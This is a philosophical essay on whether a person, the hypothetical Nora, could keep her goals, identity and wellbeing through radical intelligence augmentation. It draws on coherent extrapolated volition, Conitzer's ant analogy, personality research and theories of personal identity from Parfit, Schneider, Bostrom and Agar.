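Part of the goal "Be loyal to my sister" carries over easily. After the operation Nora can still see and hear her sister, who matches the person in Nora's old model much as one right-hand end of the corridor matched the other. Loyalty is harder to carry over. At present it means taking her sister's side and helping her get what she wants, and Nora can seldom tell in advance when what her sister wants would be bad for her. At step 3 she could tell constantly. She might foresee that the café her sister plans to open would fail within a year, and that a quiet word with the bank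 would stop it from opening. The old state "I helped my sister" now corresponds to two states, "I did what she asked" and "I did what will turn out best for her". Each is about half a match for the old state, like the middle square, so the translation gives Nora no reason to prefer one to the other.

Nora has more information than the ant, though. She may remember telling her sister an unwelcome truth about a boyfriend and not hearing from her for a month, and she has opinions about people who meddle. She could also ask her sister, who would probably have an opinion about the bank.

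### What she would want if she knew more

Nora could also ask what her earlier self would have wanted if she had understood the choice. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to decide what a very powerful AI should do for humanity. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him, since he would have chosen box B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

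Yudkowsky then extends the idea beyond missing facts to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". Fred may want to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, while saying that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified at his earlier self once the hatred had faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, adds that the AI should act on these extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most people's would agree.

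Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation of a person can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable or random the result is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as with someone who would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result. At a medium distance, they would agree only after a long education, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible even with patient explanation.

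Nora at step 2 might be a short or medium distance from Nora now, but at step 4 she would surely be a long distance away. Yudkowsky gives distant selves much more power to forbid than to command. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Under this rule, Nora might accept an extrapolated self's warning that she would regret selling her house, but she would want a much better explanation before leaving her husband on that self's advice.

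The rule is less useful for the ant because, as far as anyone can tell, it has no beliefs about what it ought to be like. Fred does have such beliefs, which is why an extrapolation can favour some of his desires over others.

### Serving an ant by its own concepts

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2025) supposes that ants could somehow have made humans serve them, to show how hard it would be to direct a superintelligent AI whose options lie beyond human concepts. The humans must do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for ants. Conitzer tells the story through seven fictional memoirs, in which the attempt fails in different ways.

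In the first case, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants begin to die, the humans don't know what to do and aren't especially troubled. In the second case, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them beside the nests. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

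Tighter limits on the humans prevent the farms but also the help. In the third memoir, the humans study the world in their spare time and identify the fungus killing the colonies, but their work for the ants changes little. In the fourth, they may only pass on information. They can tell ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on their theories, but only through actions an ant would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal treatment, and the colonies collapse.

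The sixth group may do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun evolves. The ants are safe but can never leave Earth, even if they would have accepted a slightly different anthill in exchange for other planets. The humans in the last memoir try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council interprets the evidence and, after much controversy, decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light and watch other colonies develop faster.

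The last scheme closely resembles extrapolated volition. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaning, because ants that could understand the options would have to be different from real ants. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying on its own theory of what is good for them. Conitzer says that leaving matters to a greater mind would be less worrying if moral facts exist, since it would be more likely than we are to discover them. This is the ambitious view of understanding again, and discovering them would help only if the greater mind also cared about them.

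Conitzer does not consider augmenting his ants. But a hugely augmented creature that tries to honour its old goals is in much the same position as his humans, whether it began as an ant or a teacher. It wastes most of its ability if it does only what its earlier self would have recognised, but to do more it has to decide what that self would have meant. Nora could at least ask for help with problems she had never thought of, and specify which kinds of help she would regard as interference. Those instructions would rule out the anteater farm, though they would not settle every case.

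### Changing one part of a brain changes others

A real operation to raise intelligence might change a person's goals by accident, though the discussion so far has assumed that the old goals remain, clear or not. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that every part of a brain depends on the surrounding parts behaving in a certain way. The parts evolved together within a narrow range of conditions, and there was no selection for making them easy to upgrade.

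Williams syndrome results from the loss of a small region of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome have difficulty with most kinds of thinking but often speak fluently. They are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon traces some of these traits to the proportions of the brain. The frontal cortex is close to its normal size while regions further back are smaller, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, have more influence than usual. If he is right, a change in the relative size of brain regions is enough to alter how a child feels about other people. Enlarging a patient's frontal cortex to improve their planning might therefore also change how they feel about strangers or their spouse.

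Yudkowsky also thinks that damage could accumulate. The brain may tolerate one or two changes but not a sixth, because each takes it further from the conditions in which its parts evolved. Some kinds of madness might take time to appear. Nora's goals might also shift so slightly at each stage that she never noticed.

Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* likewise warns that attempts to improve complex evolved systems often fail or backfire when the systems are poorly understood. It is sensible to ask why natural selection has not already made a proposed improvement. Sometimes the reason is a constraint that has since weakened. A larger brain needs more food, which was often scarce for our ancestors and is now cheap in many places, and a baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis, which matters less when surgeons can perform caesareans. Brains also adapt to a good deal of injury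 and change. So the argument doesn't show that every augmentation would distort Nora's character, but it gives her a reason to prefer small augmentations with long pauses between them, and to have other people watch for changes in her that she might miss.

### Evidence from the human range

Nobody can yet raise a person's intelligence far enough to test these arguments, so psychologists compare people who already differ in intelligence. *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports 3,543 meta-analytic correlations covering 79 personality traits and 97 cognitive abilities. Each combines the available data on one trait and one ability. The data come from the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*, which draws on research from 1925 to 2013. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Stanek and Ones count .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30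 as large.

Neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, correlates −.08 with general mental ability. *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, a book appendix by Stanek and Ones (2023), bases this figure on 571 sets of results from 403,087 people. The correlation for depression is −.18. Agreeableness has fewer and smaller links with ability than any of the other four broad traits, perhaps because two of its components, compassion and politeness, relate to ability in opposite ways. Compassion correlates .26 with general mental ability, while politeness tends to have smaller, negative correlations with cognitive abilities. Extraversion as a whole is almost unrelated to ability, conscientiousness has mostly positive links with it, and openness to new ideas and experiences has the strongest links.

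These figures allow a rough guess about step 2, if it means three standard deviations above average (a level that about one person in 740 reaches) and the correlations hold that far up. A typical person at that level would be less neurotic than about 60% of the population and more compassionate than about 78%. The difference is modest for neuroticism and larger for compassion, but very able people would still vary widely in both. The compassion figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it combines only 17 sets of results from 357,568 people. Those sets average about 21,000 people each, so a few very large samples may account for most of the result.

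Studies of gifted people suggest something similar. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites a meta-analysis in which gifted people scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on openness than others. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of the gifted group are more open than the average person in the comparison group. The paper also reports that gifted students scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on neuroticism.

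None of this shows that greater ability changes temperament. Stanek and Ones suggest that depression may impair thinking, that low ability may make people more anxious, and that a harsh environment may affect both mood and ability. If the first explanation is right, a drug that improved Nora's memory might do nothing for her mood. A better test would follow the same people as their ability rose, but no study has done this for a rise as large as the one Nora is considering.

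Long-term studies show how much temperament changes without augmentation. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed up a group of 1,208 Scottish children born on one of six dates in 1936. When the children were about 14, their teachers rated them on self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and desire to excel. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to do the same. The researchers combined each set of ratings into a single dependability score.

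None of the six characteristics correlated significantly across the 63 years, and neither did dependability. A more complex analysis, which allowed for differences between raters, found significant stability in moods and nearly significant stability in conscientiousness. The true stability may be higher than the simple correlations suggest, because teachers rated the pupils but the pensioners rated themselves, and these ratings measure different things even when the questions are identical. Those who took part at 77 had also been abler and more dependable than average as children, and a weak correlation could easily be missed in a sample of 174.

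Harris and colleagues also describe studies over shorter periods. In one, Harvard graduates' scores at about age 22 and about age 67 correlated at .20 for neuroticism, .19 for extraversion and .38 for openness. Among men followed for thirty years from middle age, the correlations ranged from .28 to .74. Temperament seems more stable in adulthood than between childhood and old age.

Intelligence is much more stable than temperament. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, tested 131 people from the same Scottish group. Their scores at 77 on a test of reading irregular words aloud correlated .72 with their intelligence scores at 11. Part of the difference arises because a good test is more reliable than a single rating on a five-point scale. Still, these people's rank in intelligence seems to have changed much less than their rank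 in temperament. So if Nora is calmer or more stubborn thirty years after an operation, the operation may not be the cause.

This evidence extends only to step 2, because psychologists can't test anyone abler than the ablest living people. Those people also grew up with their abilities, whereas Nora would acquire hers as an adult with a marriage and a settled character. And their brains all share one general design. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but would be quite similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Extending the human correlations to step 3 would be like comparing bright and dull chimpanzees to find out what humans value. Such a study might have found that the bright chimpanzees were slightly calmer, but it would hardly have helped anyone predict human values such as keeping promises to the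 dead.

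## Is the greatly augmented person still the same person?

If an operation greatly changed Nora's goals and temperament, her husband might say she was a different person, meaning that her character had changed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson separates this from the question of persistence, which is whether she still exists. If she doesn't, Nora died during the operation and somebody else woke up with her memories and new abilities.

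Philosophers disagree about what keeps a person in existence, so Nora can't settle whether she would survive by asking an expert. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers. About 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological account, 17% a biological one, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. The others were unsure, thought there was no fact to find, or gave some other answer. Nora would therefore have to work out what each theory implies for her.

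### What each theory implies for Nora

Animalists hold that Nora is a living organism and exists for as long as that organism stays alive, whatever happens to her mind. She would survive steps 2 and 3 because her body would still be alive, and step 4 too, unless the new mind required so much machinery that the surgeons discarded her body. Survival in this sense guarantees her little, because the same organism would also survive an operation that wiped out all her memories. Animalism also has trouble with transplants. Suppose surgeons moved Nora's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain on which thought depends, into another woman's head and left Nora's body breathing but unconscious. Most animalists would have to say that Nora was the unconscious body, but her husband would surely think she was the woman who had received her cerebrum.

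On psychological theories, Nora survives as whoever inherits her mind in the right way. In the simplest version, a later person is Nora if she remembers Nora's experiences. The philosopher Thomas Reid found a flaw in this in 1785. In his example, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, later captures an enemy flag as an officer, and eventually becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, yet the boy is not the general. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. In *Future Minds* (2008), the philosopher Susan Schneider considers this result "abysmal" for the theory as it stands.

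The usual repair is to require only psychological continuity, the overlapping chain, rather than direct memory. The general is then the same person as the boy, because the officer links them. On this version Nora easily survives step 2. She also survives steps 3 and 4, provided each stage inherits enough from the one before, even if almost nothing of the teacher is left at the end. Going straight from her present mind to step 4 might break the chain.

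*Transhumanism and Personal Identity* (Hughes, 2013) describes a variant by Max More, a leading figure in transhumanism, which hopes to use technology to go far beyond present human limits. More bases identity on values instead of memories, so a radically changed person is still the original if the change fits or fulfils the original's values. People who prize self-transformation can therefore change more without losing their identity, while people with no strong values are at greater risk. Nora and a colleague could have the same operation, and she might live while he died, because she had wanted to be transformed and he had never much cared. That seems wrong as an account of who exists, though it is quite plausible as an account of whose character has survived.

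McMahan's view that people are embodied minds falls between the biological and psychological theories. To survive, Nora needs enough of her brain to remain capable of consciousness, but she doesn't need her memories or most of her body. If surgeons add tissue without damaging the regions that make her conscious, she can survive steps 2 and 3. She could even survive a sudden leap to step 4, which might be fatal on a psychological theory. But replacing those regions all at once would probably kill her, however well the new ones copied her memories. *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2017) also mentions minimalist accounts, on which a person continues as long as bare sentience does. These accounts would allow Nora at least as much change.

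If an indivisible soul makes Nora who she is, she could survive any amount of change to her brain or character. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, counts this as an advantage of the soul view for anyone who hopes to become posthuman. The disadvantage is that nobody could tell whether Nora's soul stayed with her through step 4 or left at step 1, when she had only become quicker at learning names.

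The last possibility is that there is no lasting self. David Hume thought that a person is only a bundle of constantly changing perceptions, and Buddhists have long held a similar view. Hughes, who accepts it, follows Derek Parfit in comparing a person to England. England has a long history and a changing set of people and institutions, but any exact date for its beginning would be arbitrary. On this view, step 4 can neither destroy nor benefit a lasting Nora, because there never was one. Schneider points out that someone who believes this might still choose augmentation because she wants more intelligence in the world. Hughes expects radical augmentation to push democracies towards laws that don't assume lasting selves, though he admits he can't say what those laws would be like.

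For the biological and psychological theories, then, the method matters more than the amount of intelligence, as it did for the ant.

### Schneider's argument

Schneider asks what all this means for somebody who has to decide. Her argument has four premises:

1. An augmentation benefits Nora only if Nora is there afterwards to enjoy it.
2. She is there afterwards only if she keeps all her essential properties, the ones she cannot exist without.
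3. A radical augmentation might remove one of them.
4. Nobody has given a principled account of which augmentations would do so.

So nobody has yet shown that radical augmentation would benefit the person who undergoes it. Schneider adds that knowingly giving up an essential property would amount to suicide.

Her argument is mainly against patternism, the psychological theory that most transhumanists hold. Patternists believe that a person is a pattern of information processing, including the person's senses, memories, attention and ways of reasoning. Schneider thinks the extreme cases are clear enough. Erasing Nora's memories of childhood would destroy something essential, while using tiny robots to repair her ageing cells would not. But it is unclear what a patternist should say about deleting the memory of a bad relationship, adding a memory chip to do better at law school, or adding a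 new sense such as a bat's echolocation. Nora's step 2 resembles the memory chip, and step 3 goes beyond any of these examples.

Erasing someone's mind clearly destroys the person, whereas a chip adds something. If only losses can destroy a person, Nora might be able to add as much as she liked. But an addition may also cause a loss. If a new part of her brain did all her reasoning in a way no human ever had, she might stop using her old way of reasoning, even though nobody had removed it.

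Not knowing where the limit lies is no evidence that it is close, but carrying out the operation would not reveal the limit either. Schneider warns in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) that people who augment themselves may each end their lives without knowing it. Whether or not she was Nora, the woman who woke up would remember being Nora and would sincerely say that she had survived. Doctors testing radical augmentation would therefore have no way to count deaths of this kind, as they can in a drug trial.

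### Walker's reply

*Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (Walker, 2008) traces the worry back to Aristotle, who asked whether you should wish for a friend to become a god. Godhood seems to be the greatest good, but your friend would have to remain what he was to receive it. Aristotle concluded that you should wish him the greatest good a human being can have.

Walker sees a further problem about consent. Adults have a right to take risks with their own bodies, so Nora might claim a right to augment herself. But if the operation replaced her with a new person, that person would not have consented, and Nora's right over her own body would not cover creating someone else. The operation would be morally closer to engineering an embryo. Walker accepts that a person's rights end when the person does, and that some changes end a person, such as rearranging all your molecules into a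 giant bacterium.

He denies that becoming posthuman has to be like that. He imagines that a flesh-eating disease destroys his body over several years, while kind Martian scientists replace each part with a device that does the same job. Eventually no living tissue is left, but everyone who knows him thinks he is the same person. So it is at least very controversial to claim that a person must remain a member of *Homo sapiens* to continue existing. An animalist would reply that the animal died during the treatment. The story is also of limited use to Nora, because it suggests only that a person can survive having their parts replaced by ones that do exactly the same job, and she is considering changes to how her mind works.

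Walker also suspects that Aristotle's conclusion seems right partly because we imagine the friend becoming a god in an instant. If the friend grew wiser over decades, too slowly to notice from day to day, we would be less inclined to say that he had gone. Walker compares this with a fertilised egg growing into an adult. This suits animalists, who already expect Nora to survive, but some psychological theorists would say that she was never an egg, because an egg has no mind for her to inherit. A three-year-old who grows up to run a department is a better comparison, because she already has a mind.

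Walker then questions whether the change has to be slow. He imagines *Homo lamarkian*, a people on a Pacific island whose babies look like ours but turn overnight, at two days old, into adults who have mastered the local language and culture. If these islanders would not be wrong to call the baby and the adult the same individual, perhaps a human could become posthuman overnight too. A critic could object that the islanders' change is natural while Nora's is artificial. Walker answers that people already decide in part who they will become, by choosing their education, friends and politics.

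Walker presents this as only a hint of an answer, which seems about right. A two-day-old baby has hardly any memories or plans that a sudden change could destroy, whereas Nora has decades of them. His cases make it easier to believe that someone could survive a very large change, but they don't show where the limit that Schneider asked for is.

### Does it help to go slowly?

Chalmers gives the case for slow change a precise form. Assume for the moment that silicon chips can support consciousness. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain with a circuit that does the same work, so that after 100 months none of the original brain is left. Call the man after *n* months $D_n$. It is hard to believe that one month's replacement could turn him into someone else, and identity carries over from one link to the next:

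$$D_0=D_1,\quad D_1=D_2,\quad \dots,\quad D_{99}=D_{100}\quad\Rightarrow\quad D_0=D_{100}$$

If a critic insists that one of these links fails, Chalmers makes the replacements smaller, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. That would mean the everyday death of neurons might be killing us without our noticing. Chalmers extends the idea to augmentation, and thinks a person could reasonably expect to survive even a change to a wholly different kind of mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage.

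Arguments of this form can lead to false conclusions. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but repeating that reasoning often enough implies that a single grain is a heap too. Similarly, Weir thinks he could survive having a Lego brick in place of 1% of his brain, because people survive comparable head injuries, but not having a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits would do the brain's work and Lego wouldn't, but Weir answers that this difference matters only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The argument is even harder to make for Nora, since an upgrade is meant to change what her brain does.

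The comparison with a heap also raises a problem for Schneider's argument against patternism. She describes the same series of 1% replacements and argues that it would be absurd to pick a percentage at which the person turns into a replica, so something must be deeply wrong with patternism. But it is just as absurd to pick the grain at which a heap stops being a heap, and few people conclude that the concept of a heap is deeply flawed. The lack of a sharp boundary may only show that survival has borderline cases.

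Parfit imagined three ranges of cases in which a surgeon could change a person by any amount, from almost nothing to everything. The changes affect only the mind in one range, only the body in another, and both together in the third, the Combined Spectrum. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, people tend to think the original person would survive even at the far end of the mental and physical ranges. They don't think so about the Combined Spectrum, because at its far end nothing of the original is left. Yet it is hard to believe that the person disappears when the surgeon changes one more cell and one more memory. Parfit concluded that in the middle of this range, the question of whether it is still the same person has no answer.

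Nora's upgrades would alter her brain and mind together, so they resemble the Combined Spectrum, though most of her body might stay the same. Going slowly would let each stage preserve a great deal of the previous one, but the final stage might still preserve little of the first.

An illustrative calculation shows how large the difference could be. The figures are invented. Suppose that each upgrade preserves 95% of Nora's direct connections to her earlier selves, and that old and recent connections are equally likely to be lost. The share of her connections to the original Nora that remain after *n* upgrades is then

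$$C(n)=0.95^{\,n}$$

| Upgrades | Connections left to the original Nora | Connections left to Nora one upgrade earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 14 | 49% | 95% |
| 30 | 21% | 95% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |

Parfit counted connectedness as strong if there are at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. If Nora starts with that everyday number, she is still strongly connected to the teacher after thirteen upgrades, when 51% of the connections remain, but not after fourteen. After sixty, she has almost no direct connections to the teacher, though an unbroken chain of strong connections still links them. A continuity theorist would say that Nora has survived, while someone who cares about the direct connections would say that very little of what matters has survived.

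Sixty upgrades leave 5% whether they take one year or sixty, and the slower schedule adds sixty years of ordinary forgetting. Smaller upgrades help only if they add up to less change. If each one kept 99%, 69 of them would still bring her below half.

It would help more if Nora could choose what to keep. Suppose she could protect a fifth of her connections, those to do with her husband, her sister and her teaching, and lost 5% of the rest with each upgrade. After sixty upgrades, she would still have about 24% of her connections. That figure may understate what she had kept, because it counts connections to do with her wedding the same as those to do with an old bus timetable.

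### The transhumanist dilemma

Parfit also argued that identity matters less than we think. Weir explains one of Parfit's reasons with a "hemisphere upgrade", in which surgeons replace half of your brain with powerful silicon circuits. You know that someone will wake up with the remaining half and many of your traits, but you still want to know whether it will be you. If a person's survival consists only of physical and psychological links, the answer depends on how many links we choose to require, even though it feels as though it must be yes or no. That choice is partly arbitrary, and it would be strange if anything as important as life or death depended on it.

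Parfit also used branching to argue that what matters is psychological connections and continuity, whether or not the person who has them is you. Suppose a machine copies your mind onto one computer and destroys the original, and this preserves enough for you to survive. Now suppose it makes two copies. They can't both be you, because they are two individuals, and neither has a better claim than the other. So it seems that neither is you, and making a second copy has ended your existence. "How can a double success be a failure?" Parfit asked. If either copy alone would have been as good as survival, having both can hardly be as bad as death. Goertzel's plan to make several versions of himself would raise this problem.

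Weir uses Parfit's argument to pose a dilemma for transhumanists. They want to become posthuman to escape death and live far better lives, which assumes that their own survival matters a great deal. To explain how they could survive the change, they say that a person is just a pattern that the technology can preserve. If Parfit is right, survival matters that much only if identity is something deeper than a pattern, such as a soul. But in that case, preserving the pattern does not guarantee survival.

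Philosophers have tried to avoid the dilemma by defending the value of the pattern. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for solids with six square faces. When he learns that these are the same thing, he should start to value those solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Similarly, people who learn that survival is only a kind of continuity should start to value that continuity. Weir replies with someone who values amethyst because he believes it prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary purple quartz, he can reasonably value it less. The amethyst comparison fits better if people value survival because they believe it is something deeper than continuity. Many probably do, though it's unclear whether they would stop caring about survival if they gave up that belief.

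David Lewis held that if a person divides, there were two people all along, who shared a body and a mind until the division. Both survive, so nobody has to choose between survival and continuity. Parfit replied by supposing that someone soon destroys one of the two copies. The person who became that copy is then dead, although somebody psychologically continuous with him is still alive. Lewis conceded that in such a case a person can reasonably want someone continuous with him to live on, but can't reasonably want that survivor to be him.

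Bostrom writes that preserving personal identity "is not everything" and that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves survived and flourished. Weir thinks this is coherent but much less attractive than transhumanists usually make posthuman life sound. He sees no appeal in leaving behind digital replicas if none of them is him. He adds that anyone who does value the connections to their future self has good reason to choose augmentations that preserve as many of them as possible, which means changing human nature very little.

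Weir's main target is replacing the whole nervous system with artificial parts, and he leaves open how far the dilemma applies to milder changes. His argument also gives Nora no special reason to avoid augmentation in general. If survival matters less than she thought, it also matters less when she goes to bed tonight, and she would still rather wake up tomorrow. The comparison changes only when an upgrade removes far more connections than a night's sleep does.

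### Objections to Parfit

It is very hard to believe that there could be no definite answer to whether one will survive. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) sets out an argument against the idea, in which a future person called Q sees a white room. If it is indeterminate whether I am Q, it is indeterminate whether I see the room. But there must be a definite answer to whether I see the room, so there must be one to whether I am Q. The notes add, perhaps not quite seriously, that this might be a reason to believe in immaterial souls.

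Parfit could reply that somebody definitely sees the room, and that the only question without an answer is whether to call her Nora. This seems to me a good reply for an observer, but it is much less satisfying for Nora, who is lying on the trolley and wants to know whether to expect white walls or nothing.

Others object that if Parfit is right about what survival consists of, survival should have no value. Parfit (1982) cites Joseph Butler, who thought Locke's theory implied that what happens tomorrow could not concern our present selves. He also quotes Richard Swinburne's remark that mere continuity "surely" has no value in itself. Parfit considers these claims too strong, and ordinary life supports him. Nora can want someone to finish her book and to remember her mother accurately without first settling whether that person will have her soul.

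It is less clear that Nora's concern for her future self should shrink as she loses connections to that self. More argues that it need not, because people may mind losing connections less when the change brings them closer to the person they want to be. Losing her impatience would break some of these connections, but Nora would hardly regard that as dying a little.

Fear of pain is also hard to match to the number of connections. Suppose a surgeon tells Nora that the woman who wakes up after the sixtieth upgrade will spend a day in agony. On the illustrative figures, only 5% of the direct connections between that woman and the present Nora will remain, but Nora's fear probably wouldn't fall by 95%. Parfit would say that her fear rests on the mistaken belief that the woman in pain must either be her or not be her. He may be right, but if the surgeon added that the woman would still remember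 Nora's wedding, Nora might well become more afraid, which suggests that the connections do matter to her.

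## Would it make sense to want such a change for oneself?

Even if Nora were convinced that she would survive every step, she might turn the offers down, because survival is only part of what she wants. A man can survive a stroke and find nothing left in his life that he cares about. Bostrom and the philosopher Nicholas Agar disagree about whether a change as large as step 3 could be good for the person who goes through it.

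### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He sets aside the cost, the medical risks and the effects on society. He also assumes that posthumans would live among others like themselves, in a society that suited them as well as ours suits us, so his argument doesn't cover Nora at step 3 as the only posthuman in her old staffroom.

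Much of his case relies on the judgement of people who already have more of something. Many able-bodied people believe they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most paraplegics find their lives worth living. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining life in return for excellent health. The people answering on the patients' behalf expected them to give up significantly more time than the patients said they would.

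Bostrom thinks something similar is true of intelligence. In his experience, gifted people are at least as eager as others to improve their talents, and he doubts that money and fame fully explain this. He guesses that if people in solitary confinement for life had musical instruments, the most musical would practise at least as hard as the rest. If gains are worth having throughout the human range, it would be odd for them to become worthless exactly where that range happens to end.

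Bostrom admits that the evidence about gifted people is thin, consisting of anecdotes and conjecture. He also notes that some people may be gifted because they always had an unusually strong desire to be. For example, a pianist who chose to practise for six hours a day as a child is not an impartial judge of whether practice is worthwhile.

Bostrom's other main argument starts from our ignorance. He thinks the range of possible posthuman lives is vast compared with the range of human ones, and he compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. When a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and forests beyond it, it seems reasonable to suppose that there is something valuable out there. This is a good reason to explore, but a larger range of possible lives also includes more bad ones, and Nora would be taking up a posthuman life without having tried it first.

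Even if a posthuman life is good, it may not be good for Nora to become posthuman. Bostrom imagines Joe Bloggs, who accepts that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. Turning Bloggs into Haydn would replace his memories, goals, skills and personality, so there might be no Bloggs left to benefit. Bostrom thinks Nora could keep all of these. He says the case for her identity surviving is strongest if:

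1. the change adds or improves abilities without sacrificing old ones;
2. it happens gradually, over a long period;
3. she freely and competently chooses each step;
4. she can still use her old abilities from time to time;
5. she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
6. she keeps many of her relationships;
7. the change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

He doesn't think a change has to meet all seven conditions. People emigrate, switch careers and convert to new religions, and he sees no reason to hold technology to a stricter standard.

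Commitments to other people can also count against the change. If Bloggs is devoted to his wife, and she cares deeply that he should not become posthuman, the change may be bad for him overall, however much it improves his mind. Bostrom calls this a special case, but it may not be so rare, since most couples have never had to consider the question.

### What Agar thinks Nora would lose

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar accepts some moderate enhancement in his book *Truly Human Enhancement* and rejects only the radical kind. Moderate enhancement raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can now reach. So he would have no general objection to step 2, but he would advise Nora against step 3.

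One of Agar's reasons is that many human goods depend on having roughly human abilities. A chess champion wins money and fame, which she could get in other ways, but she also experiences developing her talent over many years. If surgeons implanted a chip as powerful as Deep Blue in Nora's brain, Agar thinks, she could win the prizes but would miss that experience. Agar (2014) argues similarly in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that Jane Austen's fiction matters to us because of what we learn from it about human beings. A reader who could foresee every misunderstanding between Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy by the third chapter might admire the sentences but would feel little suspense.

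Bostrom replies that people who have learned to enjoy Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs, and that posthumans could create new art for themselves. The Notre Dame reviewer likewise suggests that if our descendants find our mathematical problems boring, they will presumably find harder ones. These replies make it plausible that an augmented life could be full of interest, but they give Nora less assurance that it would include her own pleasures.

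Agar also thinks that radical change would replace the standards Nora used to judge the result. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens turn people into "pod people", who keep their memories but no longer love anyone. They are satisfied with the change and try to convert everybody else. Agar doesn't think it is objectively bad to be a pod person, but he thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even though the human would be glad afterwards. He says much the same about becoming a chimpanzee, which he doesn't consider objectively worse than being human.

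This weakens Bostrom's appeal to experienced judges. If Nora were delighted with her life at step 3, she might be judging it by standards the operation had given her. But not every change of mind is suspect in this way. Unlike a pod person, a paraplegic who discovers she can still enjoy her friends and her work has, by her old standards, corrected a mistake. Nora's later satisfaction would therefore count for more if she could explain it in terms she accepts today. She could probably do that at step 2, but perhaps only in part at step 3.

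Agar writes as if the values at risk were those of the human species. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, argues that an individual's own values matter more. He imagines a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Capitalists are human, but she still has reason to resist becoming one. On the other hand, a person deeply troubled by having emotions might not lose much by joining the pod people. Davies's version seems more plausible, and it makes the case against step 3 depend on who is considering that step.

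### Remembering a life without caring about it

Another of Agar's arguments concerns autobiographical memory, a person's memory of the events of her own life. According to modern theories, the brain stores only an outline of each event and fills in the rest using the person's current knowledge, skills and interests. The former US president Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar suspects that Reagan still had the outlines but had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

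Agar worries that radical enhancement might change Nora's interests so much that she would no longer bother to reconstruct her old memories. She would have excellent records of her life, but the day a struggling pupil finally understood fractions might seem as trivial to her as an ordinary bus journey does now. His example is Anaplian, a woman in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who gains great strength, new senses and control over her own pain, and then cares less and less about who she used to be.

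In a discussion of Agar's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compares this to a game against one's future self. A young woman deciding whether to start smoking wants to be healthy later, but once she is addicted she will prefer to smoke. Her future self is therefore an opponent, and she can win only by never starting or by restricting what that self can do. Similarly, Nora can't rely on her radically enhanced self to look after what she cares about now. Agar adds that people generally care more about their future than their past, so her enhanced self probably would too.

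This is why Agar can set aside whether Nora would strictly still exist. He distinguishes numerical identity from what he calls evaluative identity, which is whatever makes her continued existence worthwhile to her. An animalist could promise Nora that she would survive step 3, but Agar would reply that this was little comfort if the survivor thought her marriage trivial. He claims only that there is a serious risk of this happening and that taking it would be unwise.

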